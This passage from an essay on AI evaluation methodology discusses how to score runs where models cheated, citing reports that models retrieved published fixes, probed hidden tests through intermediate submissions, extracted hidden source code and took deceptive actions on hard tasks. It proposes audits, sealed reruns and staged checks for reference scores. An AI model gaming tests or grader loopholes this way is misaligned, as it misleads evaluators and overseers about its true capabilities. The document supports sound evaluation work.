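Counting tainted passes as failures is simple and gives the model no credit for work it didn't do, so it's a sound rule for a competition. But it's a harsh measure of ability, because a model that copied a fix it could easily have written gets the same result as one that couldn't have written it. This is also unsafe in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model that takes every available shortcut will look less capable than it is.

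Discarding tainted runs assumes that the model would have passed the discarded tasks as often as the rest. But models seem to cheat more on hard tasks, which they would pass less often. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks to finish the work or appear to finish it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites METR's risk report of May 2026, which found that on tasks that take people more than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate. If the tainted tasks are the hard ones, discarding them makes the test easier and leaves the score too high.

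If the evaluator ran each task several times, it can discard only the tainted attempts and keep the rest. Every task then still counts, except those on which the model cheated every time. The corrected score will still be somewhat too high if the model cheats only when it gets stuck, because the remaining attempts are the ones that went well.

### A floor and a ceiling

Cursor's audit and sealed rerun of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro show how well the corrections that take less work would have performed. The 63% of passes that had retrieved the fix accounted for 54.9 of the original 87.1 points, leaving 32.2 points from untainted passes.

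Counting the tainted passes as failures would therefore have given about 32%. The sealed rerun gave 73.0%. If all the untainted passes held up in the rerun, the model recovered 40.8 of the 54.9 points that came from tainted passes, or about three-quarters.

The three-quarters figure is approximate because a model doesn't pass exactly the same tasks every time. If a tenth of the untainted passes failed in the rerun and nothing else changed, the model recovered about 80% of the tainted passes. If instead a fifth of the original failures passed in the rerun, it recovered about 70%. Comparing the two runs task by task would give the exact figure.

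Counting the tainted passes as failures gives a rough lower bound on the true score, and the raw score gives a rough upper bound. The lower bound is too high if the audit missed tainted runs, and the upper bound can be too low if some runs failed because the model spent its time looking for the answer to a task it could have solved itself. The range here, 32% to 87%, was too wide to be useful, and only the rerun narrowed it.

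Discarding the tainted passes would have given a surprisingly accurate score. Removing those 54.9 points leaves 45.1% of the attempts, and 71.4% of those passed, which is within 2 points of the sealed score. But this result depends on an odd choice to discard attempts that retrieved the fix and passed while keeping those that retrieved it and failed.

A consistent rule would discard attempts that took the fix from the web (57% of attempts, according to Jain) and those that took it from the project's history (9%). If no attempt did both, 66% were tainted. In that case, nearly all of the remaining 34% passed, and the corrected score would be 95%, higher than the raw score. If the 9% all fell within the 57%, the corrected score would be 75%. The 95% figure is possible because the remaining attempts may be mostly on tasks easy enough that the model didn't need to look up the fix.

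### What a sealed rerun assumes

A sealed rerun has weaknesses, but it replaces the guess about q with a measurement, so it's usually the best treatment when the evaluator has the resources for it.

Rerunning only the tainted tasks can inflate the corrected score by giving the model a second chance that it doesn't get on the other tasks. For example, suppose a model solves any given task on half of its tries, always works honestly first, and looks up the answer whenever that fails. It passes every task, but half of the passes are tainted. If the evaluator reruns only those tasks in a sealed harness, the model solves half of them, and the corrected score is 75% when it should be 50%.

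Cursor avoided this bias by rerunning the whole test. Anthropic reran only 11 flagged questions out of 1,266 on BrowseComp, too few for the bias to have mattered much. With 90 tainted passes out of 500, the bias could change the score noticeably, so A or B would do better to repeat all 500 tasks.

Sealing can also take away legitimate help other than online documentation. Cursor's harness removed even the older history entries, which programmers read to learn why the code is written as it is. Epoch AI deletes only the later entries, which keeps that help available.

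For UserSWE, Wu and colleagues let agents read general technical documentation but not fetch the task's own discussion threads, later versions of the software or finished fixes, wherever those are stored. The harness records outside lookups, and a lookup invalidates a run only if it returned protected material about the task and the agent used it. This rule is harder to enforce than cutting the network connection, but it lets honest agents keep using general documentation.

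An evaluator could estimate how much legitimate help sealing removes by running the open and sealed harnesses on tasks with no published answer. Those tasks have no fix to find, so a drop in the score would have to come from lost access to documentation, broken software or chance. If sealing lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 2 points there, then roughly 2 of the 14 points it lost on SWE-Bench Pro had probably been earned legitimately, and 75% would be a better estimate than 73%.

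The evaluator should audit the rerun as well, since sealing closes only the routes that somebody knew about.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

With a pass rate, the choice of treatment can't move the score by more than the share of tainted runs allows. Other scores have no such limit. METR's 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model's fitted success curve falls to 50%, can be longer than any task in the test, because the curve continues past the data. (It's a measure of difficulty rather than of how long the model can work alone.)

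METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw reasoning. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task ruled out. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

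METR detected more cheating than it had for any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It then calculated the time horizon in three ways. The table also shows two figures for GPT-5.4:

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | About 5.7 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) | Not reported |
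| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | About 13 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it didn't consider any of the three Sol results a robust measurement. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

Discarding gave such an uncertain result because a strong model's time horizon is estimated mostly from the long tasks. If a model passes nearly all the short tasks, those tasks only show that its time horizon is longer than they are. To find the length at which success falls to 50%, the evaluator needs tasks on which the model often fails. METR has few of them. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left several of the long tasks with no data, which suggests that Sol cheated on every usable attempt at them.

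Without those tasks, the curve has to be extended from shorter ones, and tiny differences there become enormous. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 75% of eight-hour tasks, and there is nothing longer. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 at one hour and 3 to 1 at eight hours. In METR's model, each eightfold increase in length divides the odds by the same number, in this case 3, so the odds reach 1 to 1 at 64 hours. Here is what happens if the pass rate on the eight-hour tasks is 5 points lower or higher:

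| Pass rate on eight-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 30 hours |
| 75% | 64 hours |
| 80% | About 280 hours |

A few lucky attempts could easily account for a difference of 5 points. Results on real tasks of 30 or 60 hours would constrain the curve, but none existed for Sol.

Even results on very easy tasks can change the curve at long task lengths. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's record, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve. The fewer long tasks remain after tainted runs are discarded, the more the estimate depends on effects like this one.

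Counting cheating as failure keeps the long tasks in the data, so the resulting interval, 5 to 40 hours, looks much tighter. But that interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts. It is calculated as if Sol would have failed every task on which it cheated. If Sol could have completed half of those tasks without cheating, the true time horizon might well be longer than 40 hours.

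A sealed rerun would have been harder for METR than for Cursor. Cursor could close two well-known routes for every task at once, while METR would have had to repair flaws in individual tasks and then check that the model hadn't found others. Rewriting the instructions might be an easier partial remedy, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. That would show how Sol performs when it cheats less, though not necessarily when it doesn't cheat at all.

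METR relied on other evidence instead of choosing one of the three figures. It compared Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research and development or had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

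This conclusion was probably reasonable, because it didn't require a precise time horizon. But the evidence for it is weaker than a sound measurement would be. The other scores came from the model's developer, and cheating could have inflated them too. A trend is also poor evidence of whether a particular model has broken it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

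### The earlier result for GPT-5.4

The two GPT-5.4 figures come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report that relies on results shared by an observer. METR's time horizon page confirms that METR added GPT-5.4 on April 10, 2026. Smith's report also wrongly describes the time horizon as the time a model can work autonomously, so its figures deserve some caution.

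If the figures are right, the treatment of cheating runs mattered much less for GPT-5.4 than for Sol. Counting cheating as success multiplied GPT-5.4's time horizon by about 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol. Both of GPT-5.4's results were within the range of METR's tasks, where data still constrained the curve.

How tainted runs are scored could still change a ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so GPT-5.4 was well behind it on the lower figure of 5.7 hours and slightly ahead on the higher one. Smith fairly calls the higher figure a failure of the benchmark, but the lower figure is only a lower bound. GPT-5.4's untainted result could have been anywhere between the two.

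### When to report a range, and when to report no number

A range is often enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. If C's floor is 64 and its ceiling is 82, and a developer's policy requires extra safeguards at 60, the developer needs them whichever treatment is right. The evaluator can publish both figures and skip the rerun.

With the threshold at 75%, the way tainted runs are treated determines whether the score passes, so a rerun is worthwhile. Suppose a sealed rerun of all 500 tasks gives 72%. Chance alone gives that score a 95% interval of about 68% to 76%, so the true figure could still be above the threshold. The evaluator should report the rerun score with its interval, the floor and the ceiling, and let the developer decide how cautious to be.

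Reporting a range is also reasonable when the choice of how to treat tainted runs adds no more uncertainty than the measurement already had. METR (2026) said in January that its intervals had historically extended by a factor of about 2 in each direction, and further for newer models. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. By comparison, the gap between 5.7 and 13 hours for GPT-5.4 is undesirable but not unusually large.

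For Sol, the three ways of treating the tainted runs gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20, and two of those results were far beyond the longest task in the test, so an average would have been meaningless. In a case like this, the evaluator should publish the number of tainted runs, the tasks they affected and any conclusions the other evidence supports, instead of a single figure.

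Sometimes the evaluator can still give a lower bound. METR reported the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours because it considers its measurements above that length unreliable. For Sol, the lower end of the strictest interval would have supported "probably at least 5 hours".

METR published all three of Sol's figures with a clear warning. This let readers see how much the score depended on how tainted runs were treated, but people can easily repeat a figure without its warning. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the problem well, but uses the 11.3 hours to place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That comparison treats a lower bound on Sol's ability as an estimate of it. Readers would be less likely to make this mistake if the figure were published as "at least 11.3 hours".

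## What to require before a score becomes the reference

METR declined to treat any single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol as reliable. But most evaluators publish one figure, and readers will keep comparing A's 60 and B's 63 with C's 82 unless people agree on a better rule. Measurement laboratories have settled similar disagreements for decades using rules that don't favour the highest result.

### How laboratories set a reference value

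Proficiency testing checks whether laboratories measure accurately. An organiser sends every laboratory a sample of the same material, such as polluted soil, and compares their results with an assigned value, the figure that the organiser treats as correct. ISO (2015), in its standard ISO 13528, describes five ways to set that value. Some have a rough equivalent for AI scores:

| Method | Where the assigned value comes from | Nearest equivalent for AI |
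|---|---|---|
| Formulation | The organiser mixes the sample from known amounts | An artificial agent with a known mix of right and wrong answers |
| Certified reference material | A certificate gives the sample's value | None |
| One laboratory | A single laboratory uses a reference method | One evaluator's validated score |
| Expert laboratories | A selected group measures the sample | Agreement among selected evaluators |
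| Participants | The organiser takes a median or similar average of all results | The median of all published scores |

A single laboratory's result can serve as the reference only if the laboratory describes its method completely, states the uncertainty and documents how the result traces back to accepted standards. ISO also recommends averaging enough repeated measurements, made on more than one sample or under more than one set of conditions. C's 82 comes from one attempt at each task in one harness, so it wouldn't qualify yet.

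A consensus isn't automatically safer. ISO warns that if many participants use the same faulty method, the consensus will be biased and its calculated uncertainty won't reflect that bias. ISO (2022) notes that choosing the assigned value independently of the participants' results generally has advantages.

Whichever method the organiser uses, the standard recommends a cross-check after each round. The organiser compares an assigned value from outside the group with the participants' typical result, and investigates if they differ by more than twice the standard uncertainty of the difference. If C's 82 were the assigned value, the organiser would compare it with 63, the median of the three scores. The difference is 19 points and twice its standard uncertainty is about 7, so the organiser would investigate, although three results are very few for this calculation. ISO's list of possible reasons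 for such a difference includes a bias in the reference method and a common bias among the participants, so the investigation would cover A and B as well as C.

National measurement institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards, run similar exercises called key comparisons. Each institute is judged by how far its result lies from a reference value and how uncertain that distance is. An error in the reference value would affect every institute's assessment, so the institutes are careful about whose results they use to calculate it.

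CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013) gives the rules for chemistry and biology. The working group in charge first decides which institutes qualify, based on their record with that kind of measurement. It then screens the results, and at this stage it can remove one only if somebody substantiates an error in the procedure or the reporting, or if the institute withdraws it. Failing an outlier test isn't enough, because a correct value can look unusual among poorer measurements.

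C is in that position if it simply elicited the model better than A and B did. Excluding the 82 because it's far from the other scores would then remove the best of the three measurements. Scoring high doesn't qualify C, though. Under the CCQM rules, if only one institute qualifies, its result becomes the reference value whatever the others report, but the working group has to judge that institute by its record, not by how impressive its result looks.

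Sometimes the institutes set no reference value. The agreement that governs key comparisons allows this in exceptional cases for technical reasons, according to a proposal to revise its guidance published by BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The institutes can still report the differences between pairs of results. For B and C, the equivalent statement would be "C's score is 19 points higher, give or take about 5 for chance". That statement is true whether C found more ability or made a mistake, and it's probably the best thing to publish until someone finds out which.

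### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

A chemist can test a method on a certified reference material, a sample whose composition an authority has established. AI evaluators have no equivalent, because nobody can certify that a model's true ability on a test is, say, 70%. The older models used in control runs are the closest substitute, but nobody has certified those models' scores either.

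Evaluators could come closer to formulation by building an artificial agent that submits the reference solution on 350 of 500 tasks and a known wrong answer on the other 150. A sound harness should report exactly 70%. But ISO cautions that a pure substance added to a sample is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally. Similarly, the agent's wrong answers are probably easier to reject than the plausible mistakes a real model makes.

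The bigger difference is that an AI model, unlike a soil sample, may react to being measured. It may look up the answer or exploit the grader, and a newer model may find a gap that every earlier one missed. CCQM advises against assuming that results are consistent when the institutes haven't compared the substance before, or when many of them use new methods. Nearly every test of a new AI model is in that position. Evaluators therefore have to repeat some of the checks used to validate a harness for each new model.

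### What AI benchmarks already require

Some AI benchmarks have formal rules. MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. Companies submit their own results, and the other submitters review them and can object before publication. Auditors also examine some submissions. Competitors have a strong motive to find mistakes, but also a motive to exaggerate them, so somebody neutral has to settle the objections.

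The most detailed rules for a capability test come from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. It gives verified status only to scores it has measured itself on hidden tasks. Outside developers who want a score verified must publish their full solution and let ARC Prize inspect the code. ARC Prize then runs the solution on a hidden set and accepts the score only if it is within 10 points of the public-set score for ARC-AGI-1, 3 points for ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points for ARC-AGI-3.

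Results from the first version show why it helps to limit the gap between public and hidden scores. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that a program from a 2020 competition scored 39% on the public tasks but 17% on hidden ones. That 22-point gap would exceed today's 10-point limit. Ryan Greenblatt's entry would pass, with 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the hidden ones.

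The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too tight. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the hidden set used for this check has 120 tasks. For a system that solves about half of them, chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points. ARC Prize uses a single run, so an honest entry could easily miss the limit by chance. A wider limit, or a second run for entries that narrowly miss it, would make more sense.

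ARC Prize's hidden tasks aren't completely secret, because it has to send them to a company's servers to test a commercial model. It requires the company to agree not to keep the data, releases a new version of the test roughly every year, and monitors the gap between public and hidden scores. If that gap narrows, the hidden tasks may be leaking.

ARC Prize also reports results from its standard harness separately from results that use a provider's own tools for managing long conversations. ISO similarly allows different assigned values for methods that aren't comparable. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 63% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 are each correct for their own conditions, so reporting them separately avoids an argument over which is right.

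Other benchmarks rely on publishing the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues note that the SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench leaderboards have begun to release transcripts with their scores. Ganhotra wants to make this kind of openness a general norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*. The audit trail would report:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
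- which details the tests require but the instructions don't mention
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gives a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test but doesn't describe how the company built or checked the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the score is sound.

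The audit trail would have exposed many of the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but it mostly documents the benchmark. A reference score also needs an audit trail for the run, because an evaluator can make a serious mistake even on a flawless benchmark. For example, Chen's own harness had a bug that compared the reference solution with itself.

Guidance from CAISI, part of the US government's NIST, covers more of the run. It suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts should at least publish their settings and how they checked for cheating. CAISI has also changed its own access rules, so its programming tests now run fully offline, while its hacking tests allow software installation and access to approved websites. It wants each benchmark's public documentation to state such rules, so that other researchers can propose changes when someone finds a new loophole. These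 are recommendations, and CAISI doesn't say how much of this an evaluator must do before others should defer to the evaluator's score.

### Acting on a score and judging others by it

After a high score, a developer has to decide whether to add safeguards in case the model is as capable as the score suggests, and other evaluators have to decide whether to treat the score as the standard for their own work. People often treat these as one decision, but the developer can reasonably decide much sooner.

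Take the earlier estimate that a score with a jump like C's has a 62.5% chance of being seriously inflated, which leaves a 37.5% chance that it's valid. Suppose the model is above the safeguards threshold of 75 if the score is valid and below it otherwise. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed danger costs 5, the expected costs are:

- with safeguards: 0.625 × 1 = 0.625
- without safeguards: 0.375 × 5 = 1.875

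On average, waiting leads to three times as much loss as acting now, so the developer should act now. With these potential losses, precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance that the score is valid is above one in six.

If evaluators adopt a false reference, A and B may copy C's fault, and forecasters may build on the wrong number. If evaluators wait, A's and B's weak elicitation goes uncorrected for a while. If the first harm is four times the second, evaluators should adopt the score only when they are at least 80% sure it's valid. If it's 19 times as large, they should be at least 95% sure. C's score has a 37.5% chance of being valid, which is well below both thresholds. If large jumps are common among sound scores, that chance would be 75%, which is still below 80%.

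OpenAI acted on this kind of uncertainty before it released Astra. While still testing the model, it announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. That is a sensible reason to take precautions, but it is far too weak a standard for choosing a reference score.

Some people would still want fast acceptance. New models appear so often that a reference score may be out of date before anyone finishes checking it. A long list of checks also favours rich evaluators, and a developer that dislikes a high score for a dangerous capability could keep demanding one more check. During the delay, A and B might go on reporting 60 and 63 for a model that can score 82, which would give the public a false sense of safety.

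The argument for strict requirements is that mistakes are hard to reverse once others have built on them. SWE-bench Verified was already standard in product launches when OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark, and OpenAI's endorsement of the replacement lasted only five months.

Separating the decision to take precautions from the decision to make C's score the reference removes much of the disagreement. Temporary precautions can address safety, the strongest reason for speed, without making the score the reference. They therefore avoid the harm a false reference does, which is the strongest reason for strictness. A and B would still lack a target for a few weeks, but they can spend that time trying C's scaffold, which they'd have to do anyway.

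### A strong result with a known flaw

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that shows how to treat a score when the evaluator has already found a fault. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which models had to gain administrative control of the research systems on a simulated company network, without human help and with no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

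AISI disclosed that a configuration error had given the models more access than it intended. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the error let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the network's outer machines. The models still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as an assumed-compromise starting point, like that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

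This changes what the 12 successes are evidence for:

| Claim about GPT-6.2 Astra | Effect of the error |
|---|---|
| It can take over this network from a foothold inside | Little, because this is close to what AISI tested |
| It can break in from outside and then take over | Large, because the models could skip the first stage |
| It is better at this test than GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably small, because the error was in the network they all faced |
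| It can take over a real company's defended network | Little, because the test had no active defenders anyway |

For the first claim, 12 successes out of 12 are strong evidence. If the runs are independent, the true success rate is at least 78% with 95% confidence. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better scaffold or a larger budget might improve it. This is reasonable for an attacker who starts inside. An attacker who starts outside must also get past the outer machines, which the models didn't have to do, so for that claim the result is closer to a ceiling.

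The error may also have skewed the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models could have used it, but the Astra models may have been better at exploiting it. Similarly, in Cursor's study, open access to the fixes helped Claude Opus 4.8 far more than Opus 4.6. Counting the successful runs that relied on the error would help show whether this happened, and rerunning the test with the error fixed would give stronger evidence. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

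Zorz lists other conditions that made the network easier to attack. A Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Any description of the result should include these conditions, even though they don't make it wrong, and should say that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

Irregular, another evaluator, had reached a more modest conclusion about one of the models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but reported no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. AISI's result does not show that Irregular elicited the model badly, because the targets and the starting access were different. Both findings could be correct.

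The flaw was no reason to delay precautions. AISI considers that the result supports OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. OpenAI's criteria for that level include an end-to-end attack on a hardened target, and a strict reader could object that an attack from inside isn't end-to-end. But the UK's National Cyber Security Centre didn't wait for a corrected test. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Companies have good reason to prepare if a model can take over a network from a foothold, because attackers can get a foothold in other ways.

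### A staged requirement

No existing standard sets out when other evaluators should defer to a capability score. The five stages below are a synthesis of the rules and cases above, ordered roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Stage | What has to happen | Share of inflated scores that pass | Chance the score is sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | The evaluator publishes its set-up, run counts, access rules and known flaws | All | 37.5% |
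| 2. Control runs | The harness gives the right result where the evaluator already knows it | 60% | 47% |
| 3. Transcript audit | People and judging models check a random sample of passes and failures | 30% | 73% |
| 4. Sealed rerun | The score holds up with the known routes to the answer closed | 15% | 94% |
| 5. Independent repeat | Another evaluator gets a similar score in its own harness | 30% | 98% |

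The percentages are invented to show how the stages work together. They start from the 37.5% chance that C's score is valid and assume that a valid score has a 90% chance of passing each of stages 2 to 5. Disclosure alone does not raise the chance that the score is valid, because an honest evaluator can accurately describe a faulty set-up. It comes first because nobody can do the later checks properly without it.

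With these figures, the score passes the 80% standard after the sealed rerun and the 95% standard after the independent repeat. An evaluator that can run only one check should usually choose the sealed rerun, which alone would raise the chance from 37.5% to 78%. But the best choice depends on the suspected fault, since closing off the web won't reveal, for example, that someone dropped failed runs from the count.

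Requirements this strict will also stop some sound scores. If a sound score passes each of four checks 90% of the time, about a third will fail at least one. A failure should therefore lead to an investigation, as in a key comparison, and not to automatic rejection. If the investigation finds a cause, the evaluator corrects the score. If the check itself was wrong, the score continues to the next stage.

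The calculation also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the error, which can easily be false. If C's grader is faulty and the second evaluator uses it for the repeat, the repeat will reproduce the error. Suppose 625 of 1,000 scores like C's are inflated. If just 40 of those have a fault that lets them pass every check as easily as a sound score, the final figure falls from 98% to about 89%. The second evaluator should therefore use its own harness and grader, even if it borrows C's scaffold to match C's elicitation.

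Even a perfect repeat can't reveal an error that affects both runs, such as memorised test items, so the score should serve as a reference only for that test under the stated conditions. Anyone who wants to use it to measure ability on other work also needs results on new tasks, preferably hidden ones like ARC Prize's.

### Applying the stages to the 82

C first publishes its settings and a full count of its attempts, and A and B see that C allowed web access when they didn't. C's control runs show nothing unusual. The transcript audit then finds that 90 of the 410 passes are tainted, as in the earlier example, so the task changes from checking the score of 82 to finding the correct score.

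C reruns all 500 tasks with the web and other known routes closed, and scores 72. Under ISO's test for a laboratory that checks its own reference value by measuring it again, the two results should differ by less than twice the uncertainty of the difference. For scores of 82 and 72 on 500 tasks, that limit is about 5 points, so the 10-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The tainted passes explain the gap, so C can withdraw the 82 on technical grounds.

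B then runs C's scaffold in B's sealed harness, with B's grader, and scores 71. The two scores differ by less than the limit, which is a little under 6 points here, so they agree. ISO allows an organiser to average compatible results, which gives a reference score of 71.5 with a 95% interval of about 69 to 74.

A and B can now learn something from their original scores, which were about 11 and 8 points below the reference. Their elicitation was weak, but the gaps were smaller than the 22 and 19 points suggested by the original 82, which was too high.

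Whether to keep the extra safeguards is a separate question. The whole interval is below the threshold of 75, so luck is no longer a good reason to keep them. Incomplete elicitation is still a good reason, because the reference score is only the best measurement so far and a better scaffold might well add 4 points. With the same costs as before, the developer should keep the safeguards if it thinks the chance of such a gain is more than one in six.

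If B had scored 60 with C's scaffold, neither score should have become the reference. C's score would have held up in its own sealed rerun but not in the independent repeat, which would suggest that something other than the scaffold differed between C's harness and B's. They could then compare their results task by task to find the cause, and publish the difference between their scores in the meantime.

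### Access, review rights and cost

An independent repeat requires the same model, which outsiders often can't get. Thesis9 reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled. A university group using the public model would be measuring something else, because refusals would lower the score. A developer that wants such a result to serve as a reference should give a second evaluator the same access.

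If that's impossible, another team could inspect the first evaluator's harness and choose some of the reruns. This is a weaker check because the second team may not notice a fault in software it didn't build. A joint evaluation, such as AISI and CAISI's 2026 assessment of the model Kimi K3, should likewise count as one measurement if both teams used the same harness.

ARC Prize can't publish its hidden tasks without ruining them as a test, so it publishes its code and has a panel of academics review its methods, though not every result. Before a score becomes the reference, at least one outside reviewer should see the hidden tasks and transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

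Developers also have legitimate secrets, and evaluators often sign agreements to protect them. The terms can limit what evaluators publish. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation would cover only confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR could freely publish only the parts that relied on public information.

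If a developer has the right to block publication, readers can't tell whether an unfavourable evaluation is missing, even if the developer never uses that right. A reference score therefore needs a written agreement that limits the developer's review to confidential details. The agreement should leave the evaluator free to publish the score, disclose any faults it finds later and publicly withdraw the score. ARC Prize has similar rules. Its donors, who include AI companies, can't delay or edit results, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it.

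Computing costs are often manageable. At AISI's median of $168 per successful run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000. ARC Prize caps each run on its hidden set at $10,000. The larger expense is usually people's time to build the test and read transcripts. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

Not every score needs all five stages. An evaluator comparing two cheap models for its own use could stop after disclosure and control runs. The full sequence makes sense when others will change their harnesses to match a score, or when a policy or forecast depends on it. Developers, governments and others who benefit from a reliable reference should then help pay for the work, because otherwise only the richest evaluators can set the standard.

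### Withdrawing a reference

A score can pass every stage and still be wrong, so it must be possible to withdraw its reference status. CCPR, the committee responsible for key comparisons of light measurements, requires the report to state any correction an institute makes to its data during the review, and the reason for it. ARC Prize can invalidate a result for breaking its rules, remove it from the leaderboard and publicly announce that it has done so. An honest mistake also needs a public notice, but it should not carry the same penalty as breaking the rules.

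The evaluator should re-examine a reference score if someone finds a new leak or grader fault, the test's makers change the tasks, or a newer model exploits a gap in the same harness. In the last case, the old score may still be right, since the earlier model may never have used the gap. The evaluator can check by searching the old transcripts for the same behaviour, which is a good reason to keep them.

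The notice must also give enough detail for others to repair their own results. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro, it published its findings but not its verdict on each task. Other evaluators therefore couldn't simply remove the faulty tasks and recalculate their old scores. If C's 82 had already become the reference, C would need to publish the list of tainted runs and the cause of the error. A and B could then tell which of their changes had improved elicitation, and undo any that had only copied C's mistake.
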